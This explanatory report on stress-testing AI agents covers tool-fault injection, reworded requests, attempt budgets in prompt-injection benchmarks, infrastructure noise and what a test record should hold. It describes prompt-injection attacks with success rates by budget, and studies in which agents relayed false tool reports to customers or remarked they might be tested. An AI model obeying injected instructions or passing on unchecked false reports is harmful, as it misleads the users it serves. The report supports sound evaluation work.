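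The fault injector makes a random draw at each tool call. If the draw selects a fault that a retry could fix, such as a timeout, the agent gets an error message instead of a result. For other faults, the tool runs but the injector alters the result, for example by returning out-of-date data. Unlike Rabanser and colleagues' software, the injector doesn't retry anything, so the agent has to handle every fault itself.

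Gupta judges whether a run succeeded by checking the end state. One task asks for the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer called Bob. The database holds two flights, priced at 500 and 300, and the agent passes if Bob ends up with a confirmed booking on the 300 flight. The wording of the agent's messages and the order of its steps don't matter. This suits tests of rewording, because two versions of a request should lead to the same booking even if the agent gets there by different routes. The check is also repeatable and takes little effort, since no person or other model has to judge the result. But it misses failures along the way. If the shop's agent refunded the right amount but skipped the identity check, it would still pass.

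In Gupta's main result, the success rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2, and the rate for GPT-4o fell from 95% to 88.75%. ReAct lost 7.5 percentage points and the more elaborate Reflexion lost 10. Rate limits were the most damaging fault, with a success rate of 93.75%, against 98.75% for timeouts, a difference of four runs out of 80. Newer models have long since replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, so the rates are of little use for judging a current agent, and the study is more valuable for its method.

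### Checking the numbers

The 96.9% cannot be a stress-free baseline, although the caption to Gupta's chart of the surface labels it as one, with ε and λ both at zero. With neither rewording nor faults, Gemini had 80 runs (20 tasks × 2 agents × 2 runs), and no whole number of successes out of 80 gives the more exact figure of 96.88%. 77 successes make 96.25% and 78 make 97.5%. However, 155 successes out of 160 do give 96.88%, and 160 is the number of runs in the original wording when those with injected faults are included.

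The results for each type of agent also suggest that the success rates include runs with faults. Reflexion's 96.3% with the original wording matches 77 successes in 80 runs. Excluding runs with faults would leave only 40 runs, and Reflexion would have needed 38.5 successes, which is impossible.

Half of the "baseline" runs had failing tools, so the 96.9% is not the success rate under nominal conditions. Five of the 160 baseline runs failed. The true baseline was between 93.75%, if all five failures happened in runs without faults, and 100%, if they all happened in runs with faults. The 88.1% after rewording (141 of 160) pools runs with and without faults in the same way, so the drop of 8.8 points is still a fair estimate of how much rewording lowered the success rate, averaged over both fault levels.

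The caption also describes the surface as pass², the share of tasks on which both runs succeeded. With 40 pairs of runs at each point, 96.88% would require 38.75 successful pairs and the chart's lowest value, 84.0%, would require 33.6, but the number of successful pairs must be whole.

Gupta states that ReAct lost 7.5 points and Reflexion 10 to faults when λ went from 0 to 0.2, exactly what they lost to rewording. The match could be a coincidence, but ReAct failed only two of its 80 runs in the original wording, so faults can't have taken away more than two successes out of 40, or 5 points, on those requests. The loss may have been larger on reworded requests, but a reader can't tell which requests the comparison covers.

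The definitions of the levels also differ between sections. In the framework section, ε = 0.1 means replacing words with synonyms, ε = 0.2 adds reordered instructions and irrelevant details, and ε = 0.3 adds paraphrases and mid-task corrections. In the experiments section, 0.1 includes reordering, and 0.2 includes paraphrases and corrections. Someone who relied on the framework section's definitions would think the agents had faced a milder test than they did.

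For faults, λ = 0.2 stands for a failure rate of 15% to 20% in the framework and 17.5% in the appendix, which is close enough. A bigger problem is that the mix of faults changes with λ. The profile for λ = 0.1 consists of timeouts, slow responses and empty replies. The profile for λ = 0.2 keeps timeouts but replaces slow responses and empty replies with rate limits, partial replies, changed formats and stale data. Gupta ran only λ = 0 and λ = 0.2. If someone later tests λ = 0.1, a comparison with the results at 0.2 will reflect a change in the kind of fault as well as the amount.

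There are also just 20 tasks, and k never goes above 2. One task that an agent always fails lowers its average by five percentage points, and two runs give little information about a failure that happens one time in ten.

These findings don't undermine the idea of a reliability surface, but they show that a level such as "0.2" can't be interpreted without knowing how the faults were applied. An agent that makes five calls per task would encounter at least one fault in about 62% of tasks at Gupta's 0.2, but in only about 10% at Rabanser and colleagues' 0.2.

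### Faults that look like normal answers

Most of the faults in Rabanser and colleagues' test came with an error message. Later work suggests that agents have much more difficulty when a tool returns a wrong answer that looks right. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 24 tasks, with at most one fault per run. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but did so in only 58.8% when the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off.

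Even the lower figure slightly overstates how well agents notice problems, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. Kraishan tried adding an instruction to check every result on one pair of models, and it made no measurable difference. Models with an extra reasoning phase noticed problems less often than their counterparts without one, by 9.3 percentage points, but they changed their next action more often and recovered about equally well.

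Kraishan's most useful precaution was to compare runs with faults against more than one clean run. At a temperature of 1.0, two clean runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The agent reached the same state as in a clean run in 59.6% of trials after a timeout and 60.4% after a wrong value. Most of these differences occur even without faults, so a tester who expected a perfect match would have wrongly blamed the faults for them. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

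The 60.4% for wrong values also shows a limit of end-state scoring. If the agent only reads the value and passes it on to the customer, the database is still correct at the end, but the customer has the wrong information.

Planned faults don't always happen. Kraishan's missing-tool fault took effect in only 71% of the trials meant to have it, because in the others the agent never called that tool. Kraishan excluded trials in which the planned fault didn't take effect and analysed the remaining 1,694 of 1,920. Including them would have credited agents with surviving faults they never encountered.

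In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on faults that produced no error message. They injected a fault only if the agent had first solved the same task without one. In one test, they changed the return date of a booking so that it fell before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same reply, yet the agents used the false date in all 149 runs.

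In another, the airline's booking tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, for instance by telling the customer that the change had gone through. An agent could discover the error only by looking up the reservation again. In 57 of the 101 runs it never did, and in 27 it did so only after relying on the report. Only the remaining 17 runs support the claim that an agent relied on the report despite having evidence against it.

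The models also differed greatly in how often they checked. One version of GPT-5.6 saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never checked and relied on the false report every time. The warning about pooling from He and colleagues also applies to Gupta's baseline, because an average over runs with different conditions can be correct and still not be what a reader wants to know.

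### Faults that don't go away

The near-perfect fault scores also depend on faults being temporary. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) used mostly permanent faults, which persist however often the agent retries. They tested two sizes of the open-weight model gpt-oss in three agent scaffolds. Faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, about 40% of the fault-free score. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its performance than the smaller one.

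This is consistent with the findings of Rabanser and colleagues, who tested different models on different tasks with faults that usually cleared up on a second try. An agent can handle brief interruptions well but have no alternative when a tool is permanently unavailable. The shop would want to know how an agent handles both, since a payment service may time out for a second or go down for the afternoon.

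| Study | What went wrong, and how often | Would trying again help? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | 20% of calls, but about 2% after automatic retries | Usually | 14 of 15 agents kept at least 95% of their GAIA accuracy |
| Gupta | 17.5% of calls, with no automatic retries | For some faults | 96.25% of runs succeeded with mixed faults |
| Kraishan | At most one fault per run | Usually, but not for a missing tool | Agents noticed 91.3% of explicit errors and 58.8% of wrong values |
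| He and colleagues | A false report that a booking had changed | Only if the agent looked up the booking | Agents relied on the report in 101 of 141 runs |
| Iannillo and Owotogbe | Mostly permanent tool failures | Mostly not | Average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 |

"Fault injection" can also refer to faults outside the tools. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes tests that flipped two bits in one of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and left every tool working normally. The 6,814 trials included fault-free ones for comparison. A high score in that test would give the shop some evidence about how well its agent tolerates faulty computer memory, but none about what the agent does when the order database times out.

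## How far can an unreported condition move a result?

Testers who inject faults or reword requests usually report doing so. Reports often leave out other conditions that affect results but aren't intended as stress, such as how many tries an attacker gets, how much memory the agent can use, how busy the servers are and whether the model reasons before it answers. Some of these conditions have changed published results by less than two percentage points, and others by more than 50.

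### How many tries the attacker gets

An attempt budget is how many tries an attacker or tester gets before the result counts. It matters most in tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides a malicious instruction in something the agent reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes one such test by Gray Swan, a company that checks the safety and security of AI models. Gray Swan started with attacks that expert testers had refined in its online arena and kept a subset that had worked against several models. It then measured how often attackers succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

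*Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) gives the numbers transcribed from a chart Anthropic published. The table adds the rate expected at ten attempts if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Model, with reasoning on | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 10 attempts, if independent | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% |
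| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% |

If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^k for Opus 4.5. This gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. Assuming independence also overestimates the rates for the other four models, and at 100 attempts it gives more than 99% for all five.

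A likely reason is that the 4.7% is an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty. If a single attempt succeeded 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the rest, the success rates for the three budgets would be 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured, and more attempts would never push the rate above 63%. But if an attempt succeeded 7.7% of the time in 61% of the scenarios and once in 2,000 tries in the rest, the rates would be 4.7%, 33.8% and 62.9%, which fits about as well. In that case, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed in 76% of scenarios. So measurements at three budgets don't settle what the success rate would be at a fourth.

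Both calculations assume the attacker learns nothing between attempts. An attacker who learns may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and the success rate could then rise faster than either calculation predicts. Testers therefore have to measure and report the success rate for each budget that matters, because they can't calculate it from the rate at another budget.

The number of attempts allowed also changes how models compare. With one attempt, attacks succeeded 2.7 times as often against Gemini 3 Pro as against Opus 4.5, but with 100 attempts they succeeded 1.5 times as often. Attack success rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly the same with one attempt, but with 100 attempts the rate was about four percentage points lower for GPT-5.1.

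Even "100 attempts" can mean different things. In Anthropic's test of its browser extension, the attacker also gets 100 attempts in each environment, but the result is the share of individual attacks that succeed, out of those the model encounters. Anthropic reports a rate for Opus 4.5 of 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Much of the difference between 63.0% and 1.4% for the same model probably comes from the different way of counting, but a reader who saw each figure next to "100 attempts" might attribute all of it to the safeguards.

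The number of scenarios also matters. In one test in the system card, an adaptive attacker targets models that operate a computer. Safeguards lowered the attacker's single-attempt success rate against Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for its reasoning mode, from 14.2% to 9.1%. But at 200 attempts, the rate was higher with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%). Every 200-attempt rate in this test is a multiple of one-fourteenth, so there were probably only 14 scenarios, and the apparent harm from the safeguards would be a difference of one scenario.

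### Newer results use a budget of 15

Anthropic has since changed the benchmark and the number of attempts allowed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from the system card for Claude Opus 5. Attackers succeeded against the model 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. According to TechFeed, the new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced the older one because Claude models had nearly saturated it.

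Claude models have probably become much harder to attack, but the drop from 63.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 does not measure how much, because the benchmark and the attempt budget both changed. Opus 4.8 is a better comparison for Opus 5, since its rate of 5.5% comes from the new benchmark and the same 15 attempts.

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes independent results on 17 benchmarks. Its prompt-injection figure is how often an attacker compromises a model within 15 attacks. iAfrica reports that the rate ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that the 15 attacks differ from one another, which is a different test from letting one attacker refine the same attack 15 times.

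A common budget makes the models on the tracker easier to compare, but it doesn't show how well they would resist a more persistent attacker. The rate for Gemini 4 Argon is 2.3%. If all the successes came from a few easy scenarios and the rest were immune, the rate at 100 attacks would still be 2.3%. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, it would be about 14%. The true rate should lie between the two for an attacker who doesn't learn, and it could be higher for one who does.

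The online shop's own rules partly determine which attempt budget matters to it. If people can start as many conversations with the support agent as they like, the single-attempt rate is a poor guide to the risk from a determined fraudster. A limit on conversations per account makes the relevant budget smaller, though people can open more than one account.

### Memory and time limits

Coding agents usually work inside a container, an isolated workspace with its own limits on memory and processing power. Anthropic discovered how much these limits matter when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to whether the model could solve the task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces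 the mismatch to how the limits were enforced. Anthropic's software shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's software allowed brief overruns.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks, with the same scaffold, under six resource settings, ranging from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement. The top models on such leaderboards are often only a few points apart, so a difference in memory could decide which one ranks first.

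Fewer crashes explain only part of this improvement. Tripling the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was small enough to be chance, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the resource cap cut errors by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Avoided crashes can therefore account for less than half of that rise.

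The rest came from approaches that work only when there is plenty of memory. On one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The limit therefore affects whether the test favours agents that use little memory or agents that make good use of plenty. Both are reasonable to test, but a buyer needs to know which limit was used and which is closer to that of its own containers.

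The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in existing software. Raising memory to five times the baseline added 1.54 points, over 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic attributes the smaller effect to SWE-bench tasks needing fewer resources. It also says time limits affect results in certain configurations, but it didn't measure by how much.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since tried to stop time limits from causing differences in results. Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours, which leading models rarely or never use up. But Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum output length, so a limit that doesn't affect most models can still affect one. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The maintainers hadn't switched on a setting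 that allows longer outputs, which they acknowledge might have helped.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that the new version of the benchmark has only 66 tasks, so a 3-point gap on it is about two tasks.

### Server load

Answers can vary from run to run even at temperature zero, where a model always outputs the word with the highest probability. In September 2025, Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained the main reason on the company's research blog, *Connectionism*.

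Part of the explanation is that computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is usually 0, because rounding loses the 1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 1, the result is 1.

A language model does an enormous number of additions to produce each word. To save time, providers process requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the server groups and orders the additions for each request, which can change the results very slightly. When two words are almost equally likely, that slight difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may then be different.

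In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Horace He and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs vary mainly because the load on the servers varies, and the batch size with it. A customer can't see the batch size or control how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the team found that this rarely affects the calculations a model does to produce an answer.

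An unreported condition can change a result considerably. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, which sells code-editing models, cites 1,000 identical runs that produced 80 different outputs. All the outputs matched once the server used calculations that don't depend on batch size.

Different wording doesn't have to change a score, since 80 differently worded answers could all be correct. An agent has more opportunities to go wrong, because one changed word early on can lead to a different tool call and then different steps. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points.

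With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two equally good agents would differ by more than 2 points in about a third of single-run comparisons. Batching probably causes only some of this variation, since tool and server speeds can also change from run to run. Anthropic has noticed, without formally measuring it, that success rates vary with the time of day, and suspects that busy servers respond more slowly.

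More runs help with variation of this kind, especially if testers spread them over several days and report how much the results differ. They don't correct for the effect of a memory limit. If a tight limit lowers an agent's score by 6 points, running the test 100 times will measure the lower score precisely but won't remove the 6-point difference.

### Reasoning modes

A single setting can change a result more than memory and server load combined. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report published in May, Conley and Chang (2026) found that turning reasoning on or off moved one model's safety result by more than 40 points. This kind of variation appeared on none of the model cards they reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

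For some tests, Anthropic publishes results with extended thinking on and off, and they show that its effect depends on the model and the task. When Opus 4.5 operated a computer without safeguards, an adaptive attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 28.6% of scenarios with extended thinking off and in none with it on. The difference was smaller in coding tests, where the rate was 17.5% with it off and 10.0% with it on. For Sonnet 4.5 operating a computer, the 200-attempt rate was 85.7% either way. Knowing only that extended thinking helped one model therefore gives a buyer little basis for predicting its effect on another.

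### Testing whether a condition matters

A sensitivity test varies one condition and keeps the others fixed to see whether the result changes by more than it would by chance. Anthropic's comparison of resource limits is an example. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher level at which the container shuts down. The two levels should be far enough apart to prevent needless crashes, but close enough that their scores differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a shutdown level of three times the recommended amount met this standard.

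Terminal-Bench's maintainers set the resource limits for version 4.0 by first running the tasks with far more resources than agents were likely to need, then looking for a reasonable limit that didn't affect the final results. They treat any later change to an agent's resources as a reason to rerun the trials.

A difference can fall "within the margin of noise" just because the test was small. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its support agent works as well at busy times as at quiet ones, and the agent completes about 95% of requests in both cases. With 100 requests at each time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 6 points either way, so the test could easily miss a drop of 4 points. With 1,000 requests at each time, the interval extends about 2 points either way, and narrowing it to 1 point takes roughly 3,650. The shop should decide before the test how large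 a difference would matter, and treat the time of day as unimportant only if the whole interval falls within that limit.

The answer also applies only to the range that testers tried. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, tripling the memory made no clear difference to the success rate, but removing the cap did. The answer may not apply to other models either, since Anthropic found that more resources helped each of the Claude models it tested, but by different amounts.

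Varying one condition at a time can also miss interactions. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten conditions with two levels each make 1,024 combinations. Testers can instead try the few pairs they have reason to think will interact, such as deadlines with tool faults, or memory limits with a new model.

### Nobody can record everything

One objection is that the list of conditions is endless. Anthropic says that, in principle, every part of the test setup can affect the score, even network bandwidth. Testers could never finish investigating every part, and readers wouldn't get through the resulting report.

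The objection is much stronger against testing every condition than against recording them. Software can automatically save the model version, prompts, resource limits, timeouts and start time for each run. This takes almost no effort, and nobody has to decide which conditions matter. Sensitivity tests take more work, so testers can save them for conditions that could plausibly change a decision. If a condition makes no meaningful difference over the range the system will meet, the published report can cover it in a line.

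Outside testers can't record some conditions, such as the batch size on a provider's servers. They can still record the provider and the times of the runs, repeat the test on different days and publish the spread of results. The reader then knows roughly how much the hidden conditions changed the result during those days, but not which of them was responsible.

A sensitivity test can't reveal the effect of a condition that nobody has thought of, because someone has to choose what to vary. Often the first sign of such a condition is that two laboratories get different scores on the same benchmark. Anthropic found its memory problem that way, and could trace the cause because it could compare its own resource limits with those used for the leaderboard.

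## What should be recorded alongside a stress-test result?

A test record describes the system, settings, stress conditions, trials and scoring behind a result. Software can save some of this automatically, but people have to supply the rest, including what they counted as normal, what they counted as a failure and what went wrong during the test.

### A complete record for the online shop's agent

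Suppose the online shop tests its support agent under nominal conditions, with reworded requests and with failing tools. A complete record could look like this:

| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | What exactly did the testers test? | Support agent 5.3, code version 8f41c2. Language model dated 14 October 2026, running on its developer's servers |
| Scaffold, prompts and tools | What surrounds the model? | System prompt 31. Tools for order lookup, identity checks, refunds and handover to staff. No internet access, no automatic retries |
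| Safeguards | What could stop a bad action? | Software blocks refunds above €200. Nothing blocks a refund without an identity check |
| Settings | How did the testers run it? | Temperature 1.0 (the default), medium reasoning effort, at most 2,000 tokens per reply |
| Nominal baseline | What does "normal" mean? | Requests in clear, complete sentences. Every tool works |
| Stress condition: rewording | What changed, how much and when? | Hurried style with typos and unfinished sentences in every customer message. On average, 38% of words in the request differ. A language model wrote five versions of each request, and staff replaced 41 of the 1,000 because they had lost a fact |
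| Stress condition: tool faults | What changed, how much and when? | 20 failures per 100 tool calls, drawn separately for each call, from the first call to the last. 60% timeouts, 30% server errors, 10% empty replies. Actual count: 1,019 faults in 5,140 calls, and no faults in 336 trials |
| Held constant | Could something else explain the difference? | Same tasks, agent, simulated customer and starting database. The three conditions alternated throughout each day |
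| Tasks | How closely does the test resemble real work? | 200 requests drawn at random from September's traffic, leaving out the 9% that included photos. Staff rewrote them clearly for the baseline. Engineers had not used any of them to improve the agent |
| Trials and attempt budget | How many tries did the agent or an attacker get? | Five trials per task in each condition, 3,000 in all. One try per trial. No attacks |
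| Failure definition | What counts as a failure? | The database ends in the wrong state, the agent skips the identity check, or its last message misinforms the customer. Handover to staff is also a failure, except in 12 tasks where policy requires it |
| Scoring | Who or what decided, and how accurately? | A script checks the database and the identity check, and a language model checks the last message. Staff rescored 100 nominal trials and disagreed with three results: two passes and one failure |
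| Computing resources | Could the test equipment have caused failures? | 2 processors, 4 GB of memory, ten minutes per trial. Seven trials ran out of time and count as failures |
| Exclusions and crashes | Which trials are missing? | 14 trials crashed because the test database did not reset. Testers reran all 14 and excluded no others |
| Changes during the test | Did the rules stay the same? | On 4 November, testers corrected a script that marked valid partial refunds as wrong, then rescored every trial. The nominal result rose from 95.8% to 97% |
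| Transcript review | Did the agent take the test as intended? | Engineers read 150 transcripts and found no shortcuts. In four, the agent remarked that it might be in a test |
| Plan | What did the testers decide in advance? | A plan dated 28 October fixes the conditions, levels and number of trials. If success under tool faults is below 80%, staff will take over refunds during outages |
| Dates and testers | When was the test, and who ran it? | 3–9 November 2026. The shop's own engineers, with no outside check |
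| Logs | Where is the evidence? | Transcripts, reworded requests, fault schedules and scoring output are in the company archive until November 2028. Outside researchers can request access |

The results belong in the same record:

| | Nominal | Reworded requests | Tool faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials out of 1,000 | 970 | 880 | 700 |
| Success rate | 97% | 88% | 70% |
| 95% confidence interval | 95.4–98.6% | 84.6–91.4% | 66.1–73.9% |
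| Tasks with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 successes | 182, 11, 4, 2, 0, 1 | 148, 20, 13, 8, 5, 6 | 66, 42, 42, 30, 16, 4 |

The intervals treat the 200 tasks as the independent observations, because trials of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Treating all 1,000 trials as independent would make the nominal interval about a third narrower and overstate its precision.

The shop announces, "Our support agent completes 97% of requests," which is the kind of summary companies usually publish. The figure is correct for the nominal trials, but customers who read it won't learn that the success rate fell to 70% when tools were failing, or that staff had tidied up the requests behind the 97%. Even under nominal conditions, the agent failed 18 of the 200 tasks at least once in five trials.

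A longer sentence would be much more informative: "In November 2026, version 5.3 completed 97% of clearly worded requests, 88% of hurriedly worded requests, and 70% of clearly worded requests when a fifth of tool calls failed."

### Describing the stress

The entry for tool faults gives the level (20 failures per 100 calls), the procedure for producing the faults, and a count of those that actually occurred. The procedure specifies the kinds of fault, when they start and stop, and how the test software chooses which calls will fail. The procedure and the note that nothing retries failed calls automatically let another tester expose the agent to a similar level of faults.

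The count shows how much of the planned stress reached the agent. In 336 of the 1,000 trials, no tool call failed, and the agent succeeded in 326 of them, or 97%. In the other 664 trials, it met at least one fault and succeeded in 374, or 56%. The overall success rate of 70% therefore measures service during a period when one call in five fails, while the 56% measures how often the agent succeeds when a request runs into a fault.

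Some of the gap between 97% and 56% may come from task difficulty. A request that needs many tool calls is more likely to encounter a fault, and it may also be harder to complete even when everything works. The shop can check this by comparing logged trials of the same task with and without faults.

For rewording, the record should include a few examples, because the share of words changed gives only a rough idea of the level. It should also note that each of the five trials used a different version of the request. With rewording, 148 tasks succeeded in all five trials across five different wordings, whereas 182 tasks in the nominal condition succeeded five times with the same wording. The 182 is a pass^5 result in the usual sense, but the 148 reflects repetition and rewording together.

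The record should describe the nominal baseline in as much detail as the stress conditions, since every comparison depends on it. Staff rewrote the shop's baseline requests in clear, complete sentences. If most real customers type quickly on their phones, the 88% stress result may be closer to everyday performance than the 97% baseline result.

The entry on what the testers held constant lets a reader judge whether the stress caused the drop. If the shop had run the nominal trials on a quiet Monday and the fault trials during a sale, slow servers could have caused part of the difference. Alternating the conditions throughout each day makes this unlikely.

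### Describing the system, the tasks and the scoring

The July 2026 *Best Practice* document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. It also advises them to state whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. The shop tested its agent with the €200 refund limit switched on. If it later removes the limit, some of the agent's mistakes will cost more, and errors the software used to block will reach customers.

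Naming a public benchmark isn't enough to identify the tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions a laboratory-protocol benchmark that OpenAI changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its report on the model o3. OpenAI wanted a harder and more realistic test, but anyone comparing the new scores with older ones under the same name needs to know about the change. The paper therefore asks developers to describe the question type and scoring method, and to print an example question with the model's answer.

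Scoring errors matter most when failures are rare. Staff rescored 100 of the shop's nominal trials and found two passes that should have been failures and one failure that should have been a pass, which suggests a true success rate nearer 96% than 97%. That correction raises the failure rate by a third, from 3% to 4%, though a sample of 100 is too small to be confident about either figure. The network recommends checking a language model's scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. When failures are this rare, that sample also needs to be fairly large.

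Crashed trials can have a similar effect. If all 14 crashes were in the nominal condition and all 14 reruns succeeded, counting the crashes as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 95.6%. The record has to state what caused the crashes, because rerunning the trials was reasonable only if the agent wasn't at fault. Here the test database caused them, but an agent could also cause a crash by sending the database a malformed command.

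The shop should also explain its correction to the scoring script, because the correction raised its own score by 1.2 points. The network advises evaluators who adjust a test to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A reader can then check whether the shop searched as hard for errors that had inflated its agent's score as for errors that had lowered it.

Logs allow this kind of checking after the test. The network recommends keeping both the log of the agent doing its tasks and the log of the model that scores it. Each run also needs a label showing whether it was a trial run, a development run or the final test. Otherwise, someone using the archive later may include unfinished experiments in the results.

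Transcripts can show failures that an overall success rate hides. Researchers at Princeton University checked transcripts from the airline customer-service benchmark against a list of rules and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. Transcripts may also contain signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and the network wants evaluators to report these alongside the results. Such signs appeared in four of the 150 transcripts that engineers read from the shop's test. A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so a transcript with no such remarks doesn't rule out suspicion.

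### Interpreting a result and repeating the test

Interpreting a result can require a less detailed record than repeating the test. To interpret the shop's 70% result, a buyer needs to know the fault rate, the kinds of fault, what counted as a failure, the number of trials and the version of the agent. The buyer can then judge whether the result applies to a business whose payment service fails far less often, or whose agent is allowed to make larger refunds.

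To repeat the test, another laboratory would need much more, including the full text of the prompts, all 1,000 reworded requests, the starting database, the simulated customer, the software that injects the faults and access to the same version of the model. If the developer withdraws that version, nobody can repeat the test exactly, however good the record is. Buyers could still interpret the result, but it would apply to a product that is no longer available.

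Some details help with only one of these purposes. The exact version of the test code is essential for repeating the test but barely helps a buyer judge whether the result is relevant. A note that the tasks exclude requests with photos is very useful to the buyer, though a laboratory that already has the task files could do without it.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication, because the developer may have used a private model version, scaffold or set of test questions. Some details could also help people misuse a model, especially in tests of chemical and biological knowledge. For these cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from it in the report. Readers still can't repeat the test, but they don't have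 to rely on the developer alone.

Outsiders also need a way to tell whether a repeat has succeeded. Another laboratory is unlikely to get exactly 970 and 700 successes, even if it does everything correctly. A reader can estimate how much the results should vary between two runs on the same 200 tasks from the shop's counts of successes per task, but not from the three success rates alone. If nothing has changed, two nominal results should be within about 1.2 percentage points of each other 95% of the time, and two results under tool faults within about 3.6 points. So a second result of 67% under tool faults would be consistent with the first, while a nominal result of 94% would suggest that something was different.

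### Fixing the plan before the test

A complete account of the published trials can still mislead readers if the testers chose which trials to publish. Suppose the shop had tried several fault rates. At 2 failures per 100 calls, about 90% of conversations with five tool calls would have no faults, and the success rate would be about 93% or better. The shop could then accurately announce "93% success under tool faults" and leave out the 70% result, and even a full record of that one test wouldn't reveal the omission.

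Preregistration makes this harder to hide. The testers write down their methods and planned analysis before they collect any data, and store the document somewhere that records the date. Medical researchers use it because drug companies have an incentive to bury disappointing trials, and Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, argue that AI developers have a similar incentive. Their protocol for AI evaluations has six phases:

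1. goals and objectives
2. evaluation design
3. project plan
4. data collection
5. data analysis
6. conclusions and review

Testers register the plan at the end of the third phase. They can keep it private, show it to selected reviewers or publish it. At the end of the sixth phase, they add the final report and explain any departures from the plan.

The protocol lets testers change their plan, for example if pilot trials reveal a broken tool or an unexpected result deserves a closer look. Carro and colleagues expect testers to revise earlier steps, as long as a reader can tell the original plan from later changes. The shop's corrected scoring script would count as a departure from the plan, but it is easy to defend because the testers rescored every trial, including those in which the agent had done well.

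A company could still run the test first, see the results, and then register a plan written to match them. Carro and colleagues think publishing the plan for comment discourages this, since reviewers may ask for changes that a company with finished results can't make. A private plan offers much less protection. The shop's plan of 28 October is a file in its own archive, so an outsider has to trust the date.

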